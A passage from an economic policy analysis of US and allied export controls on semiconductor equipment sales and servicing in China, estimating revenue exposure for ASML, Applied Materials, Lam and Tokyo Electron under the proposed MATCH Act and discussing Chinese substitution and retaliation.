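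The committee's figures combine machines and service, so they allow only a rough estimate of lost service revenue. Service made up about 12% of ASML's China revenue in 2024 and 38% of Lam's worldwide revenue in fiscal 2025. If service made up between 12% and 38% of the $1 billion drop, the three American companies lost $120–380 million a year in service revenue. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of their combined revenue.

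Some of the growth in China was also temporary. CSIS found that Chinese fabs had bought machines and spare parts early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought. Stockpiling parts brings suppliers income sooner but reduces later orders, so a few good years after a restriction do not show that the restriction cost suppliers nothing.

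Restrictions on more customers would cost American suppliers more. When the United States briefly extended its restrictions in 2025 to companies at least half-owned by already restricted ones, Applied Materials estimated that it would lose $600 million of revenue in fiscal 2026 because it could no longer supply certain machines, parts and services without a license.

### Whether allied rivals took the work

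American toolmakers complain that they lose business to foreign competitors because of unequal rules. The committee's figures support this for new machines. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to restricted Chinese companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the American companies' sales fell by more than half.

But most of that foreign revenue did not come at American companies' expense. ASML's sales made up $2.98 billion of the restricted sales in 2024, and no American company makes competing scanners. Tokyo Electron, which sold the other $1.23 billion, is the better comparison because it competes directly with Applied and Lam in deposition and etching. It sold more to restricted Chinese companies that year than the three American toolmakers combined.

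The complaint that foreign rivals will take the lost business is weaker for service. If Lam's engineers leave a fab, Tokyo Electron cannot easily maintain Lam's machines, because it does not have Lam's software, drawings or parts. The fab's own technicians or an independent repair firm would probably do the work. Tokyo Electron benefits later, when the fab replaces an old machine or equips a new line and prefers a supplier that can still maintain what it sells.

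Allied companies also face some American limits. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for several American licenses to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China and to two fabs linked to Huawei. The committee found that BIS had approved none of the applications it reviewed. This put ASML at a disadvantage only for repairs that needed American parts.

The American companies have so far lost little revenue from restricted customers, whose share of the companies' worldwide revenue fell from 3.4% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2024. But two of the three companies earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from customers that were on the lists by February 2025, so they had much more to lose once the later listings took effect.

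### Chinese suppliers and the rules on buying from them

Another objection to the controls is that they push Chinese fabs toward domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the House committee. CSIS put the 2023 figure at 9.6%, and the research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. Chinese press reports gave a share of about 35% for 2025. The estimates probably do not all cover the same equipment, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

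China was already trying to replace foreign machines before the United States restricted them. A 2015 government plan aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips by 2025. CSIS found that research spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the American controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

American policy gave fabs a strong reason to switch suppliers. In 2019, YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain, according to a Nikkei report cited by CSIS, even though no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. The company was responding to what had happened to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm that lost access to American chips in 2018. Fabs may therefore turn away from a foreign supplier because they fear a service ban, even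 if no government imposes one.

China has also pressed fabs directly to buy domestic machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment for new capacity would be Chinese before they could build or expand a fab. The government had not published the rule, and officials relaxed it for advanced lines where Chinese machines were not yet available. Such instructions can shift a lot of sales, because state-owned companies provided 69% of the five large toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. Foreign suppliers would therefore lose some sales even without new export controls, and estimates of a ban's cost should exclude those sales.

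Chinese suppliers have made much less progress in lithography than in etching and deposition. China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), while its own program aimed to make about five immersion scanners in 2026. This difference fits the argument that restrictions encourage substitution, but scanners are also harder to make. CSIS concluded that technical difficulty explains Chinese progress across the chip industry better than export controls do. It noted that Chinese companies came to dominate solar manufacturing equipment without any American controls.

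ASML's executives have described the threat from Chinese competitors differently. In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the company's usual argument that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competition, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, did not see Chinese lithography makers as a competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Both could be right if a ban would give Chinese companies that motivation. But Fouquet's view suggests that ASML would not lose much business to them for several years.

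### How much ASML could lose under the MATCH Act

The published estimates of ASML's exposure count different things.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Figure usually cited for service | $1–1.5 billion a year | Service revenue in China |
| Morningstar | €5–7 billion | Sales in China that the bill could threaten |
| Bank of America, as reported | 14–15% of revenue | Revenue at risk |
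| *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch newspaper | Up to $9 billion | All sales in China |
| ASML's forecast for 2026 | About 20% of sales | Expected sales in China, with or without the bill |

The service figure and the $9 billion come from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and Morningstar's estimate comes from ABC News. The service figure is close to the €1.3 billion implied by ASML's 2024 accounts.

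The middle estimates agree fairly well. ASML expected sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, so Bank of America's percentage works out to €6.2–6.8 billion, within Morningstar's range. ASML's forecast for China comes to about €9 billion, which is more than the bill would threaten because it includes sales to customers such as Samsung and SK Hynix, whose existing Chinese fabs would be exempt under the bill's published texts. ASML could also keep much of its service revenue if American officials approved most licenses under the December version.

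China took 19% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce, or about €2.1 billion in total. To reach the forecast 20% for the year, ASML would have to sell China at least twice as much in the second half as in the first. Chinese fabs may be buying early because of the bill, though ASML also planned to deliver far more machines worldwide in those months.

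China provides a smaller share of ASML's revenue than it did in 2024, when it provided 36%. In October 2025, ASML said it expected its China sales to fall significantly in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). If the newer forecast is right, those sales will be only about 12% below their 2024 level in euros. China's share of revenue fell much further because sales elsewhere grew quickly.

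### Whether other customers would replace the sales

Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of the threatened machine sales to other countries, and later results support this view. ASML said in October 2026 that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Joseph Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). Its contract liabilities, mostly customer payments for goods it has yet to deliver, had risen from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion since the start of the year.

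Immersion scanners are probably the easiest of the affected machines to redirect to other buyers. Advanced fabs outside China use them alongside EUV scanners, and ASML (2026) planned to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, from around 130 machines a year. ASML would be unlikely to expand capacity if it expected to depend mainly on China, where a ban could remove many buyers. But it has not said how much of the unmet demand is for immersion scanners rather than EUV.

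Dry scanners would be harder to sell outside China. China accounted for 64% of the ones ASML sold in 2024, and in 2025 ASML reported weak demand from makers of ordinary chips elsewhere. But the published bills would not bar dry scanners from every Chinese fab, so ASML might keep many of its sales there.

Some executives have argued that the location of new fabs matters little to toolmakers in the long run. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded from growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else." This is plausible for fabs that make chips for the world market, but less convincing for fabs that China subsidizes to replace imports, since other countries would have no reason to build them.

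ASML cannot redirect service revenue in the same way, because the machines stay in China. It could send some engineers and parts to other customers, but those customers would not need more repairs just because Chinese fabs had lost theirs. At ASML's usual margin, losing €1.3 billion of service revenue would cost it about €650 million in gross profit a year, or around 4% of its 2025 total. The company could absorb that easily during the present boom, but the loss would be more painful in a slump, when machine orders fall sharply and service keeps money coming in.

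### Contract claims and staff in China

A supplier that stops honoring maintenance contracts may have to compensate its customers, whose losses could far exceed the value of the contracts. ASML's China service revenue in 2024 averaged roughly €1 million for each of the about 1,400 machines it had installed there. A scanner idle for 30 days would cost its owner €43 million at €1,000 a minute, which is less than ASML's own figure for a stopped machine. But suppliers usually limit their liability for lost production and allow for export controls in their contracts, so customers would struggle to recover anything like that amount under normal contract law.

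Chinese law makes the outcome less predictable. A 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue those that carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against them. In 2026, according to IO+, China also issued decrees threatening foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then face penalties in China for refusing to make a repair that would bring penalties in the United States.

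ASML's Chinese subsidiaries and staff would be the most exposed. A local manager who cancels a service visit on orders from the Netherlands would still have to answer to Chinese authorities. ASML would also have to find other work for its service engineers or pay to dismiss them.

### Retaliation against suppliers and their countries

Japan received the clearest reported threat of retaliation over servicing. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars. Japan did not introduce a general service ban, but there is no public evidence that the threat was the reason.

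Toyota does not make chipmaking machines, so the threat would have shifted the cost of a service ban to a much larger industry. European carmakers faced a similar problem in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The dispute showed the Dutch government how quickly China could harm industries far larger than Dutch toolmaking, although it did not involve servicing.

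China has also restricted mineral exports several times during disputes over chips. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their first order controlling equipment exports, China said it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, it banned exports of both metals to the United States a day after new American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

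China's 2025 rare-earth controls affected toolmakers more directly, because chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets. ASML began preparing for such restrictions in early 2024 and had seen no material effect on its customers, according to its *Strategic report*. China suspended some of the controls until November 10, 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML's experience therefore does not show how long it could rely on its stocks and alternative suppliers if China enforced the full controls.

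By October 2026, observers expected Beijing to respond to the MATCH Act by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. Such limits could also hurt American toolmakers, even though they must already follow the service rules that the act would impose on their competitors.
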